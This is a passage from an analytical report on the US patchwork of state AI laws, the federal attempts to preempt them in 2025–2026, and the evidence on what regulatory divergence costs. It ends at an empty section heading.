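# Fragmentation of AI law: the US state patchwork and divergent international rules

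## State AI laws and the federal attempts to override them

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence (AI). State legislatures have written their own laws, which differ in whom they cover, what they require and when the duties start. The European Union and other governments have passed AI laws that differ from the American ones and from each other. This situation is usually called fragmentation, and the American part of it a "patchwork". Business groups and the Trump administration say the patchwork raises costs, slows innovation and weakens safety, and since 2025 they have pressed Congress to override the state laws. Their opponents reply that states acted because Congress did not, and that states can correct their mistakes and copy what works elsewhere.

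State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law, according to MultiState, a company that tracks legislation. Other trackers report different totals for the same year, mainly because they define an AI bill differently. One may count every bill that mentions AI, including bills that set up a study committee or ban fake sexual images, while another may count only bills that put duties on private companies. Some count a bill twice when both chambers have a version of it, and a tally made in June leaves out bills that governors sign in the fall. These totals are a fair measure of legislative activity, but they don't reliably show how many laws any one company has to obey.

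### What the state laws regulate

Most of the laws in dispute fall into three kinds. The first kind, frontier-safety laws, applies to developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 is the leading example. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, it requires each large developer to publish a plan for finding, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together for their focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

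Laws on automated decisions affect ordinary businesses much more, because they can apply to deployers (the companies that use an AI system on customers, applicants or employees) as well as the developers that build it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required both to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans and housing. In May 2026, the legislature replaced it with a law that mostly requires notices.

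A third kind of state law regulates chatbots. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think it is human, and to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

### Ceilings, floors and moratoriums

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. How much it displaces depends on the form Congress chooses. For example, New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Suppose Congress passes a law that allows 15 days. If the federal rule is a ceiling, meaning states may not be stricter, it overrides New York's deadline and developers have 15 days everywhere. If it is a floor, New York keeps its 72 hours, and the federal rule overrides only longer state deadlines, such as 30 days. Congress could instead pass a moratorium, which bans states from making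 or enforcing AI laws for a set period, with or without a federal rule in their place. Without a federal rule, developers would have no legal deadline.

Only Congress, or an agency making a rule under powers Congress gave it, can preempt state law. An executive order is the president's instruction to his own officials. Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order President Trump signed in December 2025 "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws", and its text does not claim to. An order can direct government lawyers to go to court or tell agencies to withhold grants, but whether those measures work depends on what judges decide and what existing statutes allow.

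### Two failures in Congress in 2025

The first major attempt was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the moratorium as covering state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempting laws that make AI easier to build or use. It would have applied to all three kinds of law above without replacing them with federal rules.

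A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern money. Senate Republicans therefore tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet access. States that wanted certain broadband money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. This condition would have put the most pressure on the states that preemption advocates worried about least. Bullock cites an objection that Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry raised at the time, that small conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it and keep enforcing their AI laws.

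A late compromise cut the moratorium to five years and tried to exempt laws on children's online safety. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated it with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then withdrew her support, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote doesn't prove that preemption has no support, although people constantly cite it as proof. The deal had already collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium.

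States kept legislating. That same month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that a California senator was adding transparency duties to SB 53 and that New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act.

In November, House Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were circulating the language of the proposed moratorium, StateScoop reported. Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A letter to congressional leaders from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) expressed "strong opposition" to both the moratorium and a rumored executive order. Republicans dropped the moratorium from the defense bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense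 bill*), and Trump then issued the executive order.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on December 11, 2025. By Bullock's account its working parts are these:

- The attorney general sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department publishes an evaluation of state laws, with a list of "onerous" ones.
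- Commerce withholds "non-deployment" BEAD money (the part not spent on building networks, by one estimate more than $21 billion) from states on that list. Other agencies look for grants of their own that they could withhold.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national transparency standard, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.
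- White House advisers draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and states' own purchase and use of AI, but only from the bill that the advisers draft. Bullock notes that the child-safety exemption does not stop the task force from suing over such a law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. A draft of the order that leaked in November criticized SB 53 by name, while the signed version names only Colorado's law. In Bullock's view, this change lowered the chance of an attack on SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

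The Department of Justice set up the task force first, in its January 9 memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The memo repeated the order's legal grounds for challenging state laws: that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are "otherwise unlawful". The second ground is weak while so few federal AI regulations exist. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, as did Elon Musk's company xAI, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled.

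Several other parts of the order depend on the Commerce list. The broadband condition applies to states on the list, the task force is meant to draw on it, and the FCC's work starts only after Commerce has identified the laws. The list was due on March 11, 2026. On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that Commerce had neither completed nor announced it, and that the broadband rules and the FTC's guidance were also late. This contradicts claims online that the list came out in March. It is less clear whether Commerce published the list later in the year. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 chronology of the year's federal moves, includes the order, a White House framework and an FTC proposal, but no Commerce list. This suggests that Commerce had still not published it, though an omission from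 a short news article is weak evidence.

On July 1, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to ask for comment on a proposed policy statement. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. The FTC's theory is roughly that a company misleads its users if a state law makes it alter a model's truthful outputs, so the state law conflicts with the federal one and must yield. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The statement is only a proposal, and even a final policy statement would lack the force of a rule.

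The order has not displaced any state law by its own force, but it has put pressure on states. Axios described White House officials intervening in Republican-led states to change bills they disliked. This may turn out to be the order's most practical effect, though it is very hard to measure from outside. Even so, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly passing the laws the president had warned them against.

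### The proposals of 2026

Because no statute backed the order, the debate returned to Congress. The 2026 proposals differ in how much state authority they would remove and what they would replace it with.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal rule in their place |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | AI laws that conflict with a national standard; details left to Congress | A "minimally burdensome" standard, in outline |
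| Great American AI Act draft, June | Laws that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports, licensed outside auditors |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Similar duties, plus federal minimum requirements and emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September | State AI laws; exact scope not public | A duty of care and a power to block releases |
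| Anthropic's draft, October | Some state AI laws | Registered evaluators and a narrow power to block |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act, November and December | No stronger state laws | Federal evaluations and a power to block dangerous models |

The White House framework, published on March 20, is four pages long, and Axios called it more a list of priorities than a plan. Senator Blackburn had already proposed a broad national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts among the first bipartisan attempts to address frontier safety and preemption together. The draft copied much of its substance from the state frontier laws, including the definition of a frontier model. It went beyond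 California's and New York's laws by requiring large developers to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization, every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

In return, states would lose for three years the power to enforce any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. They could still enforce general laws and rules on how companies offer and use AI once it is built. But many state laws do not separate building from using, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. A rule on how a company presents a chatbot to the public would probably remain enforceable. If the same law also requires changes to how the company trains or tests the model before release, a court would have to decide whether the law specifically regulates development. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* listed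 California's law on training data among those that states could no longer enforce.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) sent a letter asking Congress to remove the preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the complaint that the draft turned a state floor into a federal ceiling. LawAI, the institute that published Bullock's analysis, liked the federal rules and considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but still thought it a net loss because of the preemption.

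Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier parts and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would have to report safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also need an annual audit and a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and the very largest would have to retain a verification organization to assess their risk controls continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a final one.

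The preemption shrank to cover only transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. According to the summary, it targets statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and preserves laws that protect minors, rules for deployers and rules for states' own purchasing. These changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office emphasized in its *ICYMI*.

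The July bill did not satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects mostly to the timing. The bill would override state laws the day it was enacted, but the market of private auditors meant to replace them would take years to build. The bill also dropped the three-year limit on preemption. It would take less authority from the states than the June draft, but would do so permanently, which descriptions of the bill as simply "narrower" can obscure.

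In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune worked on a separate bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases subject to challenge in federal court, and override state AI laws. No text was public, so it is unclear how much state law the bill would have overridden. Days later, ARI (2026) and a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for "a strong floor" that left states free to go further.

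Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating a draft bill, which Politico obtained and published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although the two bills' thresholds of harm are nearly the same. They differ more in procedure, because the FRONTIER Act has the Secretary issue an order that the developer then contests, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a court first. The draft would also require evaluators only to register, while the FRONTIER Act requires a license.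 It would override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. On November 19 Trahan released a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. The same day Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. A release from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" and says it would include civil penalties and an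 emergency power to stop dangerous models. Defense of state laws has always come from both parties, and Maloy's statement stressed room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

By December 4 the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers of advanced models to get federal approval before each release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) observed that these two bills and the revised FRONTIER Act do not preempt stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable". By contrast, the leading bipartisan draft in June would have suspended SB 53.

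None of this is law. Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends in January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which is why Jung argued in June that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise. A floor now needs the same 60 votes. Trump would also have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork. A floor would almost guarantee that the patchwork continues, because it would leave every stricter state law in force.

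A federal floor also creates a problem that a ceiling avoids, because someone has to decide whether a state law is "more protective", a question Broadband Breakfast listed among the things to watch. Incident reporting shows why this can be hard to decide. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, but the June draft defined a reportable incident more broadly in one respect than the state laws do, because it did not require that harm had occurred. Compared with a federal rule that combined that definition with a 15-day deadline, New York's law would produce faster reports of fewer events. The bill would have to specify whether judges should compare the two laws as wholes or clause by clause.

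## The case for one national rule, and what divergence costs

A federal floor would keep the patchwork, so the choice between a floor and a ceiling depends largely on what the patchwork costs. Business groups say that cost is very high, but most of the figures they cite measure the cost of complying with an AI law, which companies would also pay under an equally strict national law.

### Fixed costs and small companies

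Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. Someone has to read it, decide whether it covers the product, write the documents and keep them current, and this takes about as long for a product with a thousand users as for one with a million. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, argues that inconsistency between state laws hurts startups more than any one of the laws does, and warns that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece by two members of the regulatory risk team at the law firm Dentons, adds that states define terms such as "high-risk systems" and "consequential decisions" differently. A company therefore has to analyze the same product again under each law.

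A simulation in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) shows why this hurts small companies most. It uses invented figures to compare a company with $2 million in revenue to one with $20 million. Each pays $200,000 in fixed compliance costs plus 5 percent of its revenue. If the fixed cost triples, the small company's operating margin falls from 13 percent to negative 7 percent, while the larger company's falls from 22 to 20 percent. The small company loses more because the fixed cost is a larger share of its revenue.

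The App Association (2025), a trade group for small technology companies, argues that the damage also reaches businesses that only use AI, because they may lose access to tools, and that investors are unlikely to pay for compliance programs. It concedes that the full financial impact "remains unclear". According to Bullock's summary, the White House's December 2025 executive order describes AI as crucial to national and economic security and says a patchwork of excessive state rules threatens to stifle it.

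### One state governing the rest

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) say that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". This is partly a complaint about who makes the rules, because people in Ohio can't vote for California's legislators but may use products that follow California's laws.

A company can easily show different notices to users in different states, but it can't cheaply train a separate model for each state. By Engine's account, Tennessee made it a felony in 2026 to knowingly train AI to do things such as simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and courts can order a company to shut down or retrain the model. A company therefore has to leave Tennessee or make the model it offers everywhere comply with Tennessee's rule. Some large developers are comfortable with a few states leading.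 OpenAI endorsed Illinois's frontier law and described it as a kind of reverse federalism, in which big states set a de facto national standard. Engine worries that a standard written for the largest developers still affects the startups that build on their models.

This argument partly conflicts with the one about fixed costs. If a company can satisfy every state by following the strictest state's rules, it does most of its compliance work once, and each further state adds little. A dozen sets of obligations cost a dozen times as much as one only if complying with one doesn't help with the others. The two complaints can't both be fully true of the same duty, but they can be true of different duties, since one audit may satisfy several states while each state's filings have to be sent separately.

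### Does the patchwork make AI less safe?

Supporters of preemption also say that divergent laws weaken safety, though the Chamber, Engine and the App Association say little about this and argue mainly from cost. The most concrete evidence concerns staff time. Wu and Liu, who ran the autonomous driving company PerceptIn, describe a pilot project in a European city that asked for a risk plan covering 40 scenarios. Their research team switched to answering regulators' questions, and a job budgeted at 20 person-days took 400. Their earlier paper, *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021), describes startups "exhausted with filing repetitive paperwork to different offices".

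But planning for 40 ways a vehicle might fail is at least partly safety work, so moving engineers onto it isn't obviously a loss for safety. The 2021 paper criticizes unclear and repetitive procedures, but it doesn't support having no rules. It also warns that companies "may go wild" and endanger the public where no rules exist.

Another safety argument for a national rule is that states are less able to detect and assess risks on their own. If frontier developers send incident reports to separate offices in California, New York and Illinois, each office may miss a weakness that two developers' models share. States also lack much of the expertise and secret intelligence that federal agencies have. For example, judging whether a model's answer would really help someone build a nuclear weapon can require classified knowledge.

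These are good reasons to have a federal office that receives reports and tests models, but weaker reasons to stop states from requiring reports too, because a developer could send the same report to every government. A better argument for uniformity is that states define incidents differently and set different deadlines. Engineers who should be containing an incident may instead have to help lawyers work out which states' definitions it meets.

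### Separating divergence from regulation

The cost of regulation is what companies would pay to obey a rule even if every state had the same one. The cost of divergence is the extra that arises only because the rules differ. A simple model separates them. Suppose that complying with the first state's law costs c, that a company operates in n states with similar laws, and that a share d of the work is new in each further state. Then:

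cost = c(1 + (n − 1)d)

The cost of regulation is c, and the cost of divergence is c(n − 1)d. For c, take $6,768, which the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated as a company's cost for a first privacy risk assessment under its proposed rules. In ten states, the model gives these results:

| Share of work that is new in each further state (d) | Total cost | Cost of divergence |
|---|---|---|
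| 0 | $6,768 | $0 |
| 0.2 | about $18,950 | about $12,180 |
| 1 | $67,680 | $60,912 |

The values of d here are assumptions. The model also assumes that every state is equally strict, and it leaves out cases where obeying one law means breaking another. In practice, d would probably fall as a company complied with more states' laws, because each new law would overlap more with the work already done.

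Even so, the arithmetic supports the business groups' case better than their own figures do, because laws that overlap heavily can still be expensive in combination. With ten states, divergence costs more than regulation itself once d exceeds one-ninth, or about 11 percent. With fifty states, the threshold is about 2 percent.

In the model, a federal ceiling as strict as the state laws removes only the cost of divergence. A moratorium with no federal rule to replace the state laws also removes the cost of regulation, but that additional saving comes from having no rule rather than from uniformity.

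### The Chamber's national estimate

Crenshaw and Richards report some of the largest estimated losses in the debate. They start from a Common Sense Institute study, which projected that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. The Chamber then used REMI's commercial model of the economy to estimate the effect of applying Colorado's requirements nationwide. If those requirements slowed small businesses' AI investment by 0.17 percent, the country could lose 92,000 jobs. If they lowered productivity by 1 percent, as the Institute projected for Colorado, the loss could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030.

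This models a single rule in force everywhere, so d is zero. At most, the result is an argument against a national law as strict as Colorado's original one, which the state replaced before it took effect. The figures are also hard to reconcile with their source. Colorado has a little under 2 percent of the US population. Scaling up the Institute's 40,000 jobs by population would therefore give more than two million, about three times the Chamber's higher figure, and Crenshaw and Richards don't explain the gap.

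They also report that 65 percent of small businesses are concerned about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. That finding bears on divergence, but it measures concern, and owners may not know which laws apply to them. The Chamber's own example shows how easily they could get this wrong. It says California's privacy rules will cost small businesses nearly $16,000 a year, and that the owner of a local coffee shop will think twice about using AI to grow across state lines. The sum matches the $15,831 annual cost for a small business in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. But the rules cover few coffee shops, because they apply only to companies that have about $28 million in revenue, handle the personal data of 100,000 people or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data.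 The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* counts at most 27,659 small businesses in California that meet these criteria. And 71 percent of the cost of the whole package comes from cybersecurity audits, which companies would need whether or not they used AI.

### California's official estimate

The $6,768 figure is 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, the average of wages for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. It is low because the California Privacy Protection Agency counted only the work that its proposal would add to existing law. The agency acknowledged that a complete risk assessment typically takes several employees months.

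The agency also did not estimate how differences between laws affect compliance costs. It noted that companies already subject to Colorado's privacy law or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, face largely similar requirements, which should save them some work, but it assigned every company the same cost instead of estimating the savings. It also left out companies with no physical presence in California. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that such companies might withdraw from California to avoid the expense. The objection is fair, because many of those companies have to deal with several states at once.

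Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, recalculated the estimate assuming that small businesses would hire consultants. At $148 an hour, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours while playing a compliance officer. The estimates were 400 to 580 hours from Claude and Grok, and 90 to 250 from ChatGPT. Using the consultant's rate is a reasonable correction for companies without in-house lawyers. The chatbots' guesses are much weaker evidence, and Rinehart calls all of the estimates "heroic".

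Rinehart uses the official numbers to put the ten-year cost of the risk-assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion, which appears to be about ten times too high. Those numbers are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which add up to roughly $490 million to $770 million over ten years before discounting.

When the California Privacy Protection Agency finished the rules in 2025, it narrowed them and lowered its estimates. It cut its estimate of the hours needed for a risk assessment by 10 percent, which brings the cost to about $6,090 at the same wage. Its ten-year estimate for the full package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, including $621 million for risk assessments and $448 million for the rules on automated decisions. The agency also projects 92,000 lost jobs in 2028 (unrelated to the Chamber's 92,000) and 358,000 new jobs by 2037.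 All of these estimates, including Rinehart's, measure the cost of regulation in one state.

### The 17 percent figure and PerceptIn

The App Association claims that compliance makes up 17.22 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system, citing the EU-funded *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The study estimated an annual compliance cost of €29,277 for a product that costs €170,000 to develop, and the percentage is the first figure divided by the second.

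The 17 percent figure has been misused. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied it to all AI spending and concluded that the EU's AI Act would cost more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main costs fall only on high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be about 10 percent of the total. Even for those systems, the full 17 percent applies only to a company that does none of the required work already. The study did find that setting up a quality management system from nothing could cost €193,000 to €330,000, a large fixed cost that supports the argument about small companies.

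Compliance also costs proportionally less for larger projects. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with proposed rules for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the capital needed to build one. Both studies estimated the cost of a single law for the whole EU, so neither measures the cost of divergence.

Fortune's account of PerceptIn's costs departs further from its source. According to Fortune, the company budgeted $10,000 to navigate America's AI regulations, paid more than $344,000 per deployment, and later went out of business. The numbers come from Wu and Liu, PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive, who give $344,000 as the average compliance cost per deployment, against about $150,000 for research and development. The $10,000 was the budget for the European pilot alone, which cost $200,000.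 Their other cases are China, where the company spent $300,000 a year on testing because no testing standards existed, and Japan, where it spent $500,000 over two years, largely on promotion meant to win officials' confidence. PerceptIn had American customers, but none of these cases took place in the United States.

Most of the company's costs came from entering markets where regulators had no settled procedure. A single rule for everyone would reduce those costs, and so would a clear rule in each place. Wu and Liu themselves want a global standard and an expert agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which would mean much more regulation than the White House wants.

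### Evidence on how much work is new

None of these estimates measures d. For risk assessments it is probably well below 1, because California's final rules include an example of how a company can reuse an assessment that complies with another state's law. The National Law Review notes that companies can also reuse GDPR assessments if they contain the required information. A company still has to check for gaps and fill them, so d isn't zero.

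The cost of divergence is probably higher for chatbots. At least a dozen chatbot bills became law in 2026, by Engine's count, and their requirements differ. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm, while Maine bans therapy chatbots. Complying with Washington's law does little to help a company that wants to offer therapy in Maine.

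The closest direct research is about federal agencies. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova used the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, to measure how far several agencies oversee the same issue. They found that companies facing more of this overlap have higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth, and that small companies are more likely to leave the industry. Inconsistency between agencies accounted for more of the harm than duplication did. These findings support the business groups' mechanism and are better evidence than the job forecasts. They don't give a value of d for state AI laws, because state legislatures often copy one another's text, while federal agencies usually write their rules under different statutes.

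### The dormant Commerce Clause

There is also a constitutional argument for uniformity, which requires no new act of Congress. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws violate it, and the Justice Department's task force includes the same theory among its grounds for suing states.

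Supporters of the theory rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona requirement that companies pack Arizona cantaloupes in the state. Under *Pike*, even a law that treats local and outside companies alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges much harder. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined breeding pigs, wherever the farm is. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. The Chamber makes the same complaint about the strictest state. The Court rejected the producers' argument, holding that a law is not invalid merely because it changes how companies behave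 elsewhere. Bullock reads the majority opinion as holding that state laws generally survive unless they purposely favor in-state businesses.

The *Pike* test survived *Ross* because the justices divided over how to apply it and most wanted to keep it. A challenger can still argue that a law's burdens far outweigh its benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argues that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock answers that this is a policy judgment New York's legislature does not share, and cites Justice Gorsuch's line in *Ross* that "policy choices like these usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". Bullock expects the best-known frontier laws to survive, but a law that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones probably would not.

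Challengers would also have to prove the burden on interstate commerce. The published estimates would be of little use, because an expense that a company would bear under any AI law, including a federal one, is poor evidence of that burden. Congress, by contrast, can impose a single national rule because it judges that one would be better, without knowing what divergence costs.

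## The case for state laws as experiments, and whether they converge

Supporters of state AI laws say the differences between them are worth accepting because states can try different rules and find out what works. The idea comes from a dissent in the 1932 Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. Oklahoma required a license to sell ice and granted new ones only where the existing supply was inadequate. The Court ruled in favor of Ernest Liebmann, who had no license. In his dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, later decisions that recognize broad power to regulate business have effectively superseded the majority's ruling.

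The case for state laws as experiments depends on the laws differing, someone measuring their effects, and lawmakers acting on the results. If every state passes the same law, there is nothing to compare, and if nobody measures the effects of different laws, companies pay to comply with them while lawmakers learn very little.

Brandeis's claim about risk also applies better to ice than to AI. Oklahoma's law mostly affected people who bought and sold ice in Oklahoma, whereas a state that regulates how a company trains a model affects everyone who uses the model. *Should Ice-making Be a Regulated Utility?*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, makes a different objection, that Oklahoma's experiment stopped private businesses from running their own experiments. Maine's ban on therapy chatbots has this drawback, since nobody can learn from Maine whether a good chatbot would help people.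 But other states can still allow them, which a national ban would prevent.

### The gap that preemption could leave

Another argument for keeping state laws is that if Congress removes them before a federal rule takes effect, no binding AI-specific duty remains in their place. This argument holds even if states learn nothing from experimenting. New York's legislature gave a reason to worry about such a gap when it amended the RAISE Act, finding that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them were publishing consistent and sufficient information.

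The ten-year moratorium of 2025 would have created such a gap. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that 40 state attorneys general, hundreds of legislators and hundreds of public interest groups opposed it. The opponents included Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, but the state's governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium. ARI makes a narrower version of the same argument when it complains that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws years before enough auditors existed.

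The argument is strong against a moratorium, but it doesn't work against a federal rule that starts the day the state laws end. Opponents of even a strict and well-timed federal ceiling therefore need another reason, such as the value of experiments. Some state lawmakers also want to lead. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* quotes Senator Edly-Allen, who championed Illinois's frontier law, as saying the state could "lead the nation by setting clear expectations". She seems to hope that others will follow Illinois, but they could do that without checking whether its law works.

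### Colorado's two laws

Besides a duty of care against discrimination, Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required deployers to run risk-management programs and carry out impact assessments. It also required reports to the attorney general. Polis signed it with reservations, complained of a "complex compliance regime", and soon formed a working group to revise it. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* gives its original start date as February 1, 2026. Legislators tried and failed to amend the duties in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session, and the legislature moved the start date to June 30, 2026.

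xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law violated its freedom of speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 with a narrower complaint. It argued that the law unconstitutionally made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity (Justice Department, 2026). This objection is unrelated to the patchwork, since it would also apply to a national law with the same terms.

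Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the changes. The legislature dropped the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. Deployers must tell people when an automated system will materially influence a consequential decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the system's part in it. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known limits.

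The lawsuit is still open. On April 27, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law or any replacement passed in that session. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI has yet to file. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline for that motion at June 11, but under the order it is 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, which were still in draft at a hearing on October 26. That would explain why the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*, last updated on November 16, lists no motion. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so it will probably take effect in January with nobody able to enforce it.

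### Did Colorado correct itself or give in?

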